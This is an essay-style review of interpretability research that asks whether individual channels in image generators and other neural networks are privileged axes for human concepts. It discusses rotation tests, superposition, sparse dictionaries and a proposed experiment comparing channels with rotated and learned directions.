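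The rotation result is good evidence that AlexNet's units are better aligned with human concepts than typical directions are, but it compares the units only with very dense mixtures. A random axis in 256 dimensions gives each unit a weight of about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or one sixteenth, so even a perfect dog detector contributes little to it. The test does not rule out that a combination of three or four well-chosen units could match a concept better than any single unit does. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) makes a similar point by setting the rotation result beside findings that one concept can involve a pattern of several neurons.

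In Zhou and colleagues' other experiments, the alignment varied with training and size. Batch normalization, which standardizes each channel over a batch of images, significantly lowered the number of interpretable units while slightly raising accuracy. They suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Because batch normalization acts on each channel separately, it should in architectural terms mark out the axes more strongly, yet it went together with less meaningful channels. BigGAN also standardizes its channels, while StyleGAN2 dropped that step. Dropping it could make single channels more useful in StyleGAN2, but the two generators differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison to show this.

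Tripling the layer's width from 256 to 768 units also produced many more distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or on how many help to classify scenes.

GAN Dissection applied nearly the same scoring to generators but left out the rotation. The missing test would rotate the layer's values, recount the matches, and then ablate both units and rotated axes to compare how cleanly objects disappear. The classifier result gives reason to expect the count to drop, since both kinds of network apply elementwise functions to convolutional channels. But it can't be used to predict the size of the drop, because classifiers can discard details that generators have to produce.

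### Axes that recur across networks

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have approached the question by checking whether the same axes recur in different systems. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes were consistent across people's brains, and also across image networks with different architectures and training goals. If the choice of axes were arbitrary, we would not expect independently trained networks to share them.

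De Varda and colleagues ran the corresponding test on 12 language models, recording each model's responses to 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the single most correlated axis in another model, then measured the correlation on the rest. They then rotated the axes at random and repeated the measurement. With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after it. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. On every feature set, rotation also reduced most models' alignment with linguistic features such as correct grammar and emotional tone.

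They also searched for the rotation that gave the best alignment. It did much better than the original axes for language features and for other models, so they call the original axes "partially canonical". A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as separate ones. Because the best rotation did so much better, the original axes' advantage over random rotation does not establish that single units are the natural parts of a language model.

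De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running vector to which each block of a language model adds its output. No elementwise nonlinear function acts on this vector, so if its axes are privileged, the cause must be mostly something else. In one family of models, the difference between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end, so most of the privilege was learned. They propose that the Adam optimizer encourages it by separately scaling the weights through which single neurons write to the stream.

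Generator channels pass through an elementwise function, while the residual stream does not. De Varda and colleagues also report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional image networks than in language models. Both facts support the view that generator channels form a privileged basis, but only by analogy.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether such axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 small networks to sort images into ten categories, rewarding some for matching a reference network's axes and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the measure of matching also depends on the overall arrangement of the data, so a network pushed away from the reference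 may have lost useful structure along with the axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of a task cause privileged axes to emerge, which would explain why they recur across networks. Generating convincing faces is a demanding task, so if this theory is right, different face generators might well develop some of the same channels.

### Superposition

The main theoretical reason to doubt that channels match concepts is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a network that compressed five features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs,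 with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

To see why rarity matters, let the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, projecting the stored vector onto the five directions gives

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, so only the right feature survives. If features 1 and 3 are active together, the projections are

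$$(0.19,\; 0.62,\; 0.19,\; -0.5,\; -0.5)$$

and the same step leaves only feature 2, which was not active at all. The arrangement works as long as such coincidences are rare.

Many visual features are rare enough for superposition. Most bedrooms have no fireplace and most portraits no earrings, and a layer with 512 channels may have to handle far more than 512 such details. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so features can interfere far less than in the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions. Superposition pushes features away from single channels even where the architecture favours alignment. However, Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks.

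The clean ablations in GAN Dissection don't rule out superposition. If 20 tree units each supplied 5% of the signal for trees and 5% of the signal for a different object, ablating all 20 would remove the trees completely but weaken each of the other objects by only 5%. The set would look clean even though every unit was mixed. GAN Dissection's labels could also hide the mixture, since each unit is named after its best-matching class. Edits to single style channels are more informative, because one channel's side effects aren't averaged with those of other channels. Wu and colleagues' best channels gave clean edits, but they were selected from 6048 and may not be typical.

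### Reading features from many channels at once

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used all of a generator's channels together to label each pixel of a generated image with a class, such as hair or nose. They enlarged every internal feature map to the size of the image, so that each pixel had a value from every channel, and trained one weighted sum of those values for each class. Each pixel gets the class with the highest sum. The training labels came from a segmentation network applied to 51,200 generated images.

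On 10,000 new images, this linear method came within 3.5% of the IoU of two nonlinear networks given the same feature maps, and within 8% for StyleGAN bedrooms and churches. With only 16 labelled images, it reached 88.1% of its full performance on StyleGAN2 faces. Xu and Zheng conclude that a well-trained GAN linearly encodes what each pixel shows, with a direction in feature space for every class.

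Such directions can involve every channel, which at first sounds like evidence against channels as natural units. But if $T$ holds the weights and $r$ the channel values at a pixel, then

$$Tr = (TQ^T)(Qr)$$

and a linear method would do exactly as well on rotated channels. High accuracy is equally compatible with one channel per class and with classes spread over thousands. To learn which is the case, one would have to examine the weights, for instance by checking how fast accuracy falls as the method keeps fewer channels, and whether it falls faster after a rotation.

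Unlike linear readability, sparsity depends on the choice of axes. He et al. averaged the changes that their pose and expression edits made to StyleGAN2's 4,928 style channels and found that a few channels had most of the influence across all their tests. Randomly rotating the 4,928 axes would spread a change in a single channel into entries typically about 0.014 times its original size, so a sparse pattern like theirs is evidence that the edits align with the channels. The evidence is moderate because they made no comparison with rotated axes and the size of a style change doesn't measure how much it alters the image.

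### Features from a learned dictionary

If a layer holds more features than channels, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have an entry for each. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) uses psychophysical experiments to compare single neurons with features from such dictionaries, because superposition can undermine explanations based on neurons. An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), notes that empirical evidence was scarce even though researchers increasingly agreed that distributed features were the better basis. It proposes judging features by how ambiguous their visual patterns are. For image editing, turning up a feature would also have to produce its pattern, and an unambiguous pattern doesn't guarantee that.

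*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses dictionary features to steer the output of diffusion models. This shows that such features can control image generation, but without matched channel edits, it does not show whether they work better than single channels.

The two options may also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, networks that imitate part of a language model using a few active features at a time, and argues that many of the learned features are single neurons "in disguise". For features the study pairs with a neuron, the neuron's activity predicts when the feature is active with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a dictionary trained on a generator mostly rediscovered the generator's channels, that would be strong evidence that the channels are a privileged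 basis, since the dictionary's objective doesn't require it to find them.

Looking only at the original axes can also hide structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network whose hidden units seem unrelated to its two inputs. After a change of basis, the first and second hidden dimensions equal the first and second inputs. The researchers intervene by replacing chosen coordinates in the new basis with values from another input, then converting back to the original basis. The same technique works in any layer of a generator, so researchers can intervene on a direction that mixes channels in the same way as on a single channel.

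### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fair test would compare channels, rotated channels and learned sparse directions in one layer of one generator, and change nothing else. Style edits scale a channel, so the test needs a way to scale any direction. For a unit vector $v$ and the feature vector $r$ at each position, let

$$r' = r + \alpha\,(v^T r)\,v$$

If $v$ points along channel $u$, this multiplies that channel by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. If $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $\alpha = 1$, it multiplies the features by the matrix from the earlier example, with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, which no setting of the styles can reproduce.

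Each set should offer the same number of candidates, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good control by chance. A layer with 512 channels gives 512 candidates. A dictionary of 4,096 features gives eight times as many, so a fair comparison would be the pooled axes of eight random rotations. Testing random mixtures of only three or four channels would also help show whether mixtures fail because they combine channels at all or because they combine so many.

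The researchers would fix the list of attributes beforehand, including some, such as "young", for which Wu and colleagues found no single channel. For each attribute, they would choose the best candidate from every set by its measured effect on one group of images and test it on another. They would make the edits produce equal changes in the target attribute, as in the AD test, and then compare changes in other attributes, changes outside the intended region, and the share of images on which the edit fails. Fitting a rotation to the attributes on the first group of images would show how much it is possible to improve on the channels.

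If channels did no better than the axes of random rotations, the successes of StyleSpace would be due more to careful selection than to the channels themselves. If channels did better than the rotations but much worse than the learned directions, generators would resemble the language models of de Varda and colleagues, whose axes are meaningful but not the best available. If channels matched the learned directions, there would be a good case for treating channels as the natural units of control, especially if the learned directions lay almost exactly along them.

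Even then, channels could outperform rotated axes without being any closer to human concepts. StyleGAN2 varies the scale of every channel from image to image during training, so its later layers have been trained on such changes but not on scaling along a rotated axis. Repeating the test in Progressive GAN, which has no styles, would help to separate the two explanations, as would edits that add a fixed amount along $v$ instead of scaling. Training several generators from different random starts would then show whether the channels that perform best recur or whether each generator has its own.
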